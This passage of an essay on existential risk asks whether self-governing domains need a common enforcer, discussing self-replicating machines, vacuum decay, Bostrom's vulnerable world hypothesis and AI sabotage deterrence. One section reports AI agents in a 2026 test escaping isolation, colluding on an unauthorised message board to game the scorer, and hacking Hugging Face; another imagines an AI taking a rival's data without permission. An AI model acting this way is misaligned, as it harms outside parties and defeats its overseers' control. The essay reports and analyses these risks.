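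People argued about the paper as soon as it appeared. On a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2000) endorsed Hal Finney's objection that Freitas imagined attackers whose machines could not run even as efficiently as green plants, but defenders whose machines could check every cell on the planet. Finney thought gray goo could destroy the world ten times over before anybody built such a defence. Bradbury (2000) strongly disagreed, arguing that existing sensors could already find very small hot spots. McCluskey (2000) questioned whether waste heat would have to limit the machines at all.

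Nobody has built the machines, so nobody can settle this by measurement. Finney's objection seems strongest against a defence that cleans up everywhere. Bradbury's reply addresses only detection, but the neighbours need both detection and cleanup.

Real machines would make fewer copies than the arithmetic suggests. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, expect a replicator to wear out or be damaged after some number of copies, or to switch to other work once there were enough of them. Freitas also doubts Drexler's laboratory accident scenario, because he thinks machines able to consume the whole biosphere would take a long, purposeful effort to develop and are highly unlikely to arise solely by accident. Peterson and colleagues likewise worry less about accidents with advanced nanotechnology than about deliberate abuse.

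That leaves accidents like the mining community's, in which people deliberately build machines and fail to contain them. The result could be a local nuisance or something much worse, depending mostly on how fast the machines copy themselves and whether they find fuel outside.

### AI that leaves the domain it works for

An AI can act in other domains without anything physical crossing the border. Suppose the mining community puts one in charge of selling its ore. The AI has to read prices, send messages and sign contracts in other domains, and everyone welcomes this. But it might also work out that a rival's private price list would help, and try to get it without permission.

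The AI's owners can forbid it to take the list, but they have to rely either on its training, which may not have had the effect they wanted, or on software barriers, which a skilful enough AI may get through. Cutting every connection to the outside world would make the AI very safe, but it could then not sell any ore.

A similar incident occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, meaning AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by themselves, and OpenAI had isolated them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past those controls, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a separate company whose website developers use to share AI models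 and data.

Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices investigating how the agents had behaved. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

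The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face later traced about 17,600 actions and found that the activity inside its systems had lasted roughly two and a half days. The only customer content involved was five datasets that appeared to be related to tests of this kind.

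This was a loss of control, because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack another company and no accident such as a flood let them out. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but its intent made little difference to Hugging Face, because the agents had still broken into its servers.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. An internal alert led OpenAI to investigate only on 19 July, eight days after the agents had first got into Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI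 made the connection to the intrusion the next day.

The case is good evidence that a capable developer can wrongly believe its barrier around an AI will hold, and that outsiders can suffer as a result without any human wanting them to. Separate systems also can't safely be counted as separate risks, because hundreds of these agents found one another and combined.

The incident is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a test that asked them to break into software, so their behaviour is little evidence of how often an AI that sells ore would do the same. More than fifty agents were using the message board within hours of the first message, but they were recruiting agents that OpenAI had already started, and OpenAI could stop the runs. An AI that had copied itself onto computers all over the archipelago would be harder to stop. Border defence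 also did some good, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion, largely with its own AI.

Informed people have drawn very different conclusions from the Hugging Face attack. Cotra, another of the investigators, calls it a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) and says it might be the last one we get. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, still puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports his view but points out that it is a personal judgment and that the incident cannot be used to estimate the rate of future catastrophes.

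The incident may not have been isolated. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI and called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has tested the claims, and IBTimes UK cautions that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks.

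Detecting an escape early is not much use if nobody stops the system. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent allegedly escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, the company detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

Even a perfect barrier around one AI would not contain the technology. Peterson and colleagues expect that knowledge of how to build very capable AI would spread quickly after the first success, and that someone would then build and release another. Neighbours would have to defend themselves against systems whose makers had never agreed to confine them.

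### Vacuum decay and Stone's list of threats

Some threats, if they are possible at all, would defeat any border defence. The usual example is vacuum decay. Physicists do not know whether empty space is in its most stable state. If it isn't, a small region might drop into a more stable one, and the change would spread outwards in a bubble at the speed of light, tearing apart all matter it met. No message travels faster than light, so nobody outside the bubble could receive a warning.

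Stone notes that calculations show spontaneous decay to be exceedingly unlikely, even over cosmic timescales, but thinks very advanced technology might conceivably trigger it. This could happen by accident in an experiment. A deliberate attacker would have to accept dying along with everyone else. Stone's example is an AI that wants to end suffering on an astronomical scale and has no interest in its own survival.

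Vacuum decay is one of ten threats to which Stone assigns two probabilities, one that the threat is physically possible and one that it would end a civilisation spread across the galaxy if somebody or something set it off. These probabilities are one author's guesses.

| Threat | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
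| Superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
| Changes to fundamental physics | 10% | 100% |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Collapse of society or loss of what it values | 10% | 100% |
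| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

Stone concludes that at least one threat on the list is extremely likely to be both real and capable of ending a galactic civilisation, and suspects the list contains fewer than half of the threats that exist. Neither column gives the chance that a disaster will happen. Stone addresses that separately, by arguing that small risks add up across many star systems and long periods.

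The conclusion that some technology could end a galactic civilisation rests mostly on self-replicating machines and superintelligence. If the guesses about those two were independent, they alone would make it 95% likely that at least one of them could do so. But they are not really independent, because both depend on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage at the limits of technology, which is disputed. Anyone who expects defenders to win should lower both numbers together, and the conclusion would then depend on much more speculative physics. Stone also makes much the same claim, with less confidence, in the *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*.

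One commenter on Stone's post made roughly this objection, arguing that most of the threats either allow a defence, as with self-replicating spacecraft, or depend on shaky assumptions about physics. The commenter thought a civilisation that had surrounded even one star with solar collectors would be almost impossible to destroy, unless our physics is badly wrong. The commenter wanted the title to refer to unacknowledged "tail risks" (very unlikely but very bad outcomes) instead of probable doom. Stone replied that one could probably disregard each threat by itself, but that together they made a convincing case that one or two were possible.

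That reply works for threats that are doubtful for unrelated reasons, as time travel and strange matter perhaps are, but less well when a single mistake about defence could make several of the numbers wrong.

However, Premise 1 requires much less than the destruction of a galaxy. Stone leaves nuclear war off the list because people on other planets would survive it, and doubts that engineered pandemics would be an effective weapon in space. Domains that share one planet have no people elsewhere to survive an attack, so a weapon that would barely affect a galactic civilisation could destroy a neighbouring domain.

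## Why some domain is likely to cause a disaster

A weapon that could destroy a neighbouring domain harms nobody until someone uses it or loses control of it. Premise 2 of the argument for a guardian is that, among many free domains, at least one will probably use such a weapon or lose control of it. People can accept this premise and still think well of nearly everyone in the archipelago, because a single domain is enough to cause a disaster.

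### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument of this kind is about the present world of states. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks this has been due to luck rather than wise policy, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

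Bostrom's main example is an atomic bomb that is easy to make. A real one needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew this when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any capable science student could have destroyed a city. Bostrom thinks it plausible that hundreds of people would have done so, out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what would happen.

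Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade, or something equally bad. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false.

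The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- *Limited capacity for preventive policing.* States can't watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes what they are doing.
- *Limited capacity for global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to act together, particularly when their vital security is at stake.
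- *Diverse motivations.* Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

In Type-1, the first of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can carry it out. One example is the glass-and-battery bomb. Another is a germ that could kill billions in a single release and that five moderately skilled people could make in a year.

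A Type-2a vulnerability gives a few powerful actors a strong reason to do something devastating. Many strategists think the Cold War became more stable once each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, largely from submarines. Bostrom asks what would have happened if submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Each side would have known that whoever struck first would survive, and fear of the other's attack might have been enough to start a war.

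In Type-2b, a great many people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons. Global warming would be an example if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is.

Type-0 requires only that sensible people decide to use a technology with a hidden danger, so it can happen without bad motives or a failure to cooperate. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the planet into strange matter. He also describes a real miscalculation, made before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. American scientists predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

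### Why domains keep the world semi-anarchic

Most archipelago designs deliberately preserve all three features. The central authority is supposed to leave domains largely alone, so each community decides how closely to police its own members. Some may choose constant surveillance, but others will form to escape it. In Nozick's framework, a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because it valued their privacy, would be a community living as it had chosen to. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He thinks even one such exception could be intolerable if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions.

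The common rules are also few by design, which limits governance between domains. UniGov is a partial exception because it can order a community to stop emitting carbon. Yudkowsky's Sysop avoids the semi-anarchic condition completely, but only because it is already the kind of guardian that is needed according to the argument.

Domains exist because people have diverse motives, but sorting people into like-minded communities could make that diversity more dangerous. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. At present they live among neighbours and colleagues who might report them. In an archipelago, they could found a town with its own laboratory, where everybody approved of the project. Outsiders would then know where to look, unless the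 founders disguised the town's purpose.

### How small chances add up

Suppose there are *N* domains, and each has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster in any one year, regardless of what happens elsewhere. One domain gets through one year safely with probability 1 − *p*. All of them get through *T* years with that probability raised to the power *NT*, so the chance of at least one disaster is

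1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*)

If a community has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, its citizens might fairly call it safe. But 1,000 such communities together have about a 1% chance of causing at least one disaster each year and a 63% chance each century.

| Yearly chance for each of 1,000 domains | At least one disaster in a year | In 100 years | In 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
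| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% |

To keep the total chance of a disaster to 1% over 1,000 years, an archipelago would therefore need each domain's yearly chance to be about 1 in 100 million. No inspector could confirm a chance that small, because people who calculate risks make mistakes far more often than that, as the Castle Bravo scientists did.

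These values of *p* are illustrations, because nobody has measured the real one. The closest historical comparison is probably nuclear war, and scholars disagree widely even about how likely that was. Bostrom cites one estimate that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding it. That would be a risk of more than 1% a year over the roughly four decades of the Cold War, from just two powers. But he notes that prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability was always very low.

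The philosopher Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to settled star systems in a comment quoted in Stone's *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*. Settling more systems protects a civilisation against local disasters, but it also creates more places where a disaster that destroys all of them could begin. For risks with no defence, such as vacuum decay, a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems would face "100 billion centuries worth of this risk per century". Ord suspects that people could fairly easily reduce the risk on one world to 1% a century. Keeping the whole galaxy at 1% would require the risk from each system to be 100 billion times lower, and he is much less sure that this is achievable. He adds that the actual risk would have to be that low, but nobody would need to be equally certain that it was.

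Ord also gives a simple model in his comments on Stone's 2025 post. Each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. Survivors can resettle lost planets. The risk of extinction per century is about 10% with one planet and 1% with two, and it is lowest with about six, at roughly seven in a million. After that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is 63%. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the model shows that a civilisation can benefit from having several domains and still be in danger from having very many.

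He doubts that population has the same effect. Doubling the number of people in a well-governed star system need not double the chance that it triggers vacuum decay, since one government still manages the risk, but doubling the number of independently governed systems might double the overall chance, because any of them could decide that safety was not a priority. If he is right, splitting one country into 1,000 self-governing domains would increase the danger even if the population did not grow.

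### Mistakes by people who mean well

A domain can cause a disaster even if nobody in it is malicious or careless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who all want what is best for everybody, where any one of them could take a step that affects the rest. If each person acts on their own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is good for the group, because whoever most overestimates the benefits goes ahead, however cautious the others are. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have overpaid, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

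Suppose an experiment would do more harm than good, and each domain's scientific council has a 5% chance of mistakenly concluding the opposite. With one council, the experiment goes ahead 5% of the time. With fourteen councils judging independently, it probably goes ahead somewhere, and with 100 it almost certainly does.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. The principle fits poorly with an archipelago, because a domain exists so that its members can act without asking everybody else. It may also prevent good decisions. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the three concede that history does not clearly support the principle.

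Nozick's case for letting communities experiment works well for new kinds of school or marriage, because outsiders can watch an experiment fail and decline to copy it. But if one domain releases an engineered pathogen, people in every other domain are exposed to a risk they didn't choose, so the argument is weak there.

### What the formula leaves out

Real domains would differ greatly in how dangerous they were. Suppose ten of the 1,000 domains each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and the other 990 each have a 1 in 10 million chance. The total is still about 1% a year, but ten domains account for 99% of it. Persuading or restraining those ten would make the archipelago about 100 times safer without interfering with the rest. But identifying them would be hard, especially since a careful domain may elect a reckless government.

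The formula also assumes that domains fail independently. If all 1,000 bought the same AI system with the same hidden flaw, many could fail at once, though disasters would happen in fewer years for the same average risk per domain. Domains can also make one another more dangerous, for example when one arms itself and its neighbours feel they must do the same.

Domains' risks are also linked when nobody knows whether a threat is real. If vacuum decay is physically impossible, it is impossible in every domain, however many there are. Suppose a technology has a 90% chance of being harmless, but if it is dangerous, each of 1,000 domains using it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster each year. Averaged over both possibilities, each domain's yearly risk is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance of a disaster within a century is about 10%, compared with 63% if the domains' risks were independent.

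Stone's claim in the 2025 post that a galaxy-wide disaster is almost inevitable assumes that such disasters are possible. In 2026, Stone estimated the probability that they are possible at 20% to 70%, so the probability of one happening can be no higher than that, however many star systems people settle. This kind of doubt is less reassuring for domains on a single planet, because nuclear weapons certainly exist.

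The risk may also change over time. Suppose the total yearly chance of disaster starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth each year as people learn to handle the technology. The yearly chances add up to about 20% over the whole future, leaving about an 82% chance that no disaster ever happens. Ord similarly writes that to survive indefinitely, people would have to cut the risk per century by some constant fraction every century, and that this might need to be a permanent and deliberate priority.

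But an archipelago where anyone can found a new community may not stay at 1,000 domains. If the number of domains grows by 5% a year while the risk in each falls by 5% a year, the total annual risk barely falls, and the chance of never having a disaster is about 2%, compared with 82% if the number stays at 1,000.

The risk in each domain might rise over time. Bostrom expects that a dangerous biological technique might at first require specialists and unusual equipment, but become easy enough for an average person after some years. If the combined yearly risk across domains started at 1% and grew by 5% a year, a disaster would become more likely than not within about 31 years, compared with 69 if it stayed at 1%.

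### Whether domains would come to agree

Stone thinks one of the strongest reasons to be less worried is moral convergence, the possibility that advanced civilisations will come to share the same values. They might do so because there are moral truths to discover, or because they evolved under similar pressures, face similar incentives or rely on similar AI systems. They wouldn't have to agree about religion or the good life, as long as they all refused to risk destroying everyone. Stone says people's fear of these threats should depend heavily on how much convergence they expect.

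Agreement on that one point seems much easier to reach than agreement on a way of life, and it would remove most deliberate attacks. But the agreement would have to be almost universal. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology, but if one is enough, cutting their number from 8,000 to 4,000 would make no difference.

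Agreement about values would not prevent mistakes either. In the unilateralist's curse, everyone shares a goal, but one of them still causes harm by misjudging the facts. The American scientists whose 1954 test poisoned people on nearby islands agreed with everyone else that the islanders should not be harmed.

Domains might also converge on something terrible. Stone thinks the most likely motive for deliberately destroying a galactic civilisation is a wish to end enormous suffering, which is a moral motive. Stone notes that if every star system followed the same program, the probability that one of them would start such a disaster would be very close to either 0 or 1. The outcome would then depend on one shared program rather than on billions of separate choices, each carrying a small risk.

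### Critics of Bostrom's hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper. Many people in the technology world were warning that small groups could do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers and other tools. Hanson was sceptical because he had seen no data showing such a trend. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than one could 2,000 years ago.

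Hanson also quotes Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the unilateralist's curse paper. Sandberg found that the deadliness of weapons rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, AK-47 rifles and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. He found no strong trend in how much damage small actors could do. One of Hanson's readers objected that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay what it cost to build.

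This evidence is strongest against Type-1 vulnerabilities, which depend on individuals and small groups. It is weaker against premise 2, because a domain may be as large as a country, with a treasury, factories and the support team needed to build a hydrogen bomb.

The past may also be a poor guide to what people will invent. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and sands made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire. Once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could start one with a little oxygen and a strong spark, and it would spread across the sand and burn everything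 in its path. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilisation could have a perfect safety record until a single discovery made a disaster possible.

Nielsen instead objects that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way. Even if somebody invented a cheap device that wiped everyone out, this wouldn't show that the invention had been nearly inevitable. He offers a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, according to which technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even under semi-anarchic conditions. He thinks people favour one or the other partly because of their training, since a physicist has seen simple rules produce violent surprises and an economist may not have. He assumed for most of his life that the world was friendly, but he now takes seriously the possibility that it is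 vulnerable.

He also argues that no technology is dangerous by itself. Fire is much less of a threat to people who have fire-resistant materials and a fire brigade. Other critics conclude that the best protection is faster research by more people, because every dangerous invention may have an antidote. This favours an archipelago to some extent, since 1,000 domains would presumably discover more antidotes than one. Bostrom accepts that a new defence can close a vulnerability, but it has to arrive in time and reach the people who need it.

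Hanson's other main objection is that "bad cases make bad law". He worries that people will accept more government because of extreme but unlikely scenarios, while giving less attention to equally extreme scenarios in which government is the danger. Bostrom admits that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of the surveillance and global governance that his argument supports. Hanson's objection is a good reason to be careful about the remedy, but it does not make a disaster in some domain any less likely.

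Premise 2 can also be true if Bostrom's hypothesis is false, because the hypothesis concerns much larger disasters. If 1,000 domains had equal populations and one of them wiped out another, it would kill 0.1% of all people. That is far below Bostrom's threshold of 15%, but it would break the promise that the destroyed domain could live in peace.

Some of Stone's critics accept more of the argument than they seem to. Buck, a commenter on the 2025 post, thinks interstellar travel will probably not doom the future because people will find a way to enforce laws, such as sending AI monitors with settlers to stop them from doing dangerous things. Lukas Finnveden agrees and expects very capable AI to arrive early enough to work out the details. A monitor that can force settlers to stop is a guardian, so both are describing a future that already has one. Finnveden also thinks defence will probably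 be easier than attack, which is a reason for optimism that does not depend on a guardian.

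## Whether domains could be safe without a common enforcer

If Finnveden is right that defence will be easier than attack, domains might be able to protect themselves. Premise 3 of the argument for a guardian is that nothing short of a common enforcer would be reliable enough. But people have long relied on threats, alliances, walls and distance for protection, and writers on the far future have proposed stranger methods, such as having everybody live in simulations.

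A guardian would have to find out what domains are building, decide what is too dangerous, and stop it. An alternative counts against premise 3 if it makes this work unnecessary or lets domains get it done without anyone who can overpower them all. Several of the proposals give the same work to someone else.

### Retaliation

A domain can promise to destroy anyone who attacks it. If other domains believe the promise, nobody has to inspect laboratories or agree on which research is too risky, and every domain can keep its own laws.

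Others will believe it only if the victim could still strike back after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this. A state is considering a first strike that would gain it *V*. With probability π, the strike destroys the enemy's weapons. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage *D*. The strike costs *I* in either case. Attacking pays only if *V* is greater than

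(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

If a state would lose 1 unit by striking and another 100 from retaliation, then with a 90% chance of success it would attack for any prize above about 12. With a 10% chance, the prize would have to be above 910. A domain can therefore make itself much safer by hiding a few of its weapons well, even if it has no way to block an attack.

Retaliation works best against a known attacker who wants to survive. After an outbreak, the victims may not know which laboratory the pathogen came from, or whether anybody released it on purpose. Stone's imagined AI that wants to end all suffering would not mind dying. The mining community's machines escape by accident, when a flood breaks the cable. The threat of punishment might persuade the community to buy a better cable beforehand, but destroying the community after the escape would not bring the machines back.

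Retaliation might also fail in a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the winner of the race would dominate everyone else so completely that nobody could strike back. If the winner lost control of its AI, the states that had held back would be ruined too. Waiting is therefore much less attractive than it was in the Cold War, when a state that waited could expect to survive.

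### Threats to sabotage dangerous projects

Domains could instead threaten to act before anything is released. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes such a system for today's great powers and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which each nuclear power can destroy the other.

They reason that a rival's attempt to build superintelligence threatens a state's survival because the rival will either lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate everyone else. Other states will therefore try to disable the project, and a government that expects this has less reason to start one.

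The sabotage would come in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival is doing. Insiders or hackers could then secretly spoil the AI's training, so that it performs worse than its makers expected. If that wasn't enough, states could openly attack the computers or their power supply, first with software and then with missiles. As a last resort, they could threaten things unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state would find it very hard to protect such a project. Nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

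They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They give the example of an AI that works at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

MAIM covers more than retaliation does, because rivals can act against a project that is likely to end in an accident or a loss of control, whatever its owner intends. But MAIM is itself a form of prevention. Foreign agents would read a laboratory's messages and corrupt its work before it had harmed anybody, so the domain would lose its freedom from interference and still have no common enforcer.

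### Whether mutual sabotage would work

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney (2025) argue that MAIM lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective. Nobody has agreed on when an AI project becomes intolerable, and states can't see one another's progress clearly. They may also be unable to tell who sabotaged them, or to retaliate.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. MAIM relies on preemptively disabling a project, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. The threat of sabotage can discourage a project even if its owner would never learn who carried out the sabotage.

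This seems right about retaliation, but attribution still matters for keeping the peace, because a domain whose computers fail may blame the wrong neighbour and attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to publicise the steps of escalation so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a war. That would help with open attacks, but secret ones work partly because the victim may think the failure was an ordinary bug.

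Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states will find it harder to follow a rival's progress than MAIM's supporters admit. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, worry that poor intelligence could lead to premature attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that both problems make conflict more likely, but say they come from racing to build superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is a reasonable argument for preferring MAIM to an uncontrolled race. It is a much weaker argument that domains could manage without a guardian, because a guardian with the right to inspect laboratories would not have to guess what was happening in them.

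Speed is another problem. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, so rivals would notice it too late. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree to act at an earlier stage if waiting for the recursion itself would leave too little time. They also doubt that the line for acting has to be exact. American generals have said that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the power grid.

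A harder objection, from Rehman and colleagues, is that a government loses its project whether it gives it up or rivals sabotage it. If it would lose nothing else, even a small chance of avoiding sabotage is a reason to go ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals can increase the penalties step by step, and that a state preparing for sabotage has to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. If it still refuses to negotiate, everyone learns how aggressive it is. To deter a determined state, rivals must therefore eventually threaten more than the project, which makes a wider war more likely.

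Much of the recent concern is about such a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Wildeford and Delaney together with a RAND working paper on preventive attack, and warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war. A government whose data centres failed during such a crisis could easily think an invasion had begun.

MAIM also has limits that its supporters acknowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it works only if dangerous AI stays in the hands of rational actors, so states must keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes. An archipelago would include whoever founded a domain, so somebody would have to decide which founders could be trusted with the chips. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that, as with nuclear security, there is always "someone who doesn't get the word". It also predicts that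 better hardware and algorithms will make any such standoff temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will delay the dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to something more stable.

Mutual surveillance also gets harder as the number of domains grows. Two superpowers have only each other to watch, but each of 1,000 domains would have to watch 999 others, and most would lack the resources. A few of the strongest would probably do the spying and sabotage, and the rest would live under several guardians that nobody had appointed.

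The more stable versions of MAIM look increasingly like a common enforcer. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to accept inspections and, eventually, to hold joint off-switches for their AI projects. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests technical guarantees that no state's AI work will upset the balance of power or undermine another state's nuclear deterrent. Each state would keep its own AI, but somebody would have to define the balance of power and check that the guarantees worked.

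### Joint action by a coalition

Domains could also promise to act together against any member or outsider that builds something forbidden. Together they could overpower any one domain, even if none was strong enough to rule the others. Unlike MAIM, this arrangement could protect small domains that have no spies or missiles of their own.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a plan for such a coalition in the present world. Its members would restrict research that contributes to the most advanced AI or could make violations harder to detect. Detection would address only secret projects. If a country outside the coalition openly went ahead, members would try to deny it what it needed and, if that failed, use whatever enforcement they had agreed on. They would begin with confidence-building measures and add the rest in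 stages. According to the proposal, it is hard to predict how well this would work, particularly against countries outside the agreement and secret projects backed by member governments.

According to *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a plan to enforce such an agreement with airstrikes assumes that AI progress passes through a stage that outsiders can detect and interrupt, and that stopping it there would prevent AI smarter than humans. If dangerous AI could be trained on a few ordinary computers, the coalition would have no obvious target.

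The members also have to be willing to act. Closing the ore mine is urgent for the neighbours whose water main is at risk, but a distant domain may enjoy the cheap metal and see no reason to pay for an expedition. A very strong member may escape punishment. Stone considers whether a settled galaxy could rely on strong norms, with several civilisations joining to contain any that grew too powerful. They would have a selfish reason to help, because none would want to be dominated. But Stone thinks this can fail in many places. A few civilisations might decide that the limit was foolish and combine their resources, and with billions of civilisations, Stone expects this to happen often.

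A coalition that always acted in time would itself be a guardian, so its success wouldn't refute premise 3. It would show that the enforcer doesn't have to be a single government or AI, which may matter more to domains that fear a tyrant than whether the premise is true.

### Technology that favours the defender

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed in 2023 deliberately speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack. He called the approach d/acc, which people often spell out as defensive accelerationism. It suits an archipelago because a domain with good enough defences can leave its neighbours alone.

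The idea works best against disease. If each infected person infects *R* others on average, an epidemic shrinks once people block more than 1 − 1/*R* of the infections that would otherwise occur. If *R* is 3, cleaner air, masks and vaccines need to block just over two thirds. These measures work equally well whether the disease comes from an attack, a laboratory leak or nature. Nobody has to inspect the domain where it started, or even know which one it was. But someone could design a more contagious pathogen. If *R* were 15, people would have to block more than 93% of infections.

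Hendrycks and colleagues are less hopeful. They think states should spread a dual-use technology widely if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put much of advanced AI in the restricted group, because cures take longer to develop than pathogens and many viruses still have no cure. They consider software a mixed case. Programs such as the Chrome browser are updated often, but an attacker needs only one hole that the defenders have missed, and the software that runs power grids or water plants may go unpatched for years, sometimes because the company that wrote it no longer exists.

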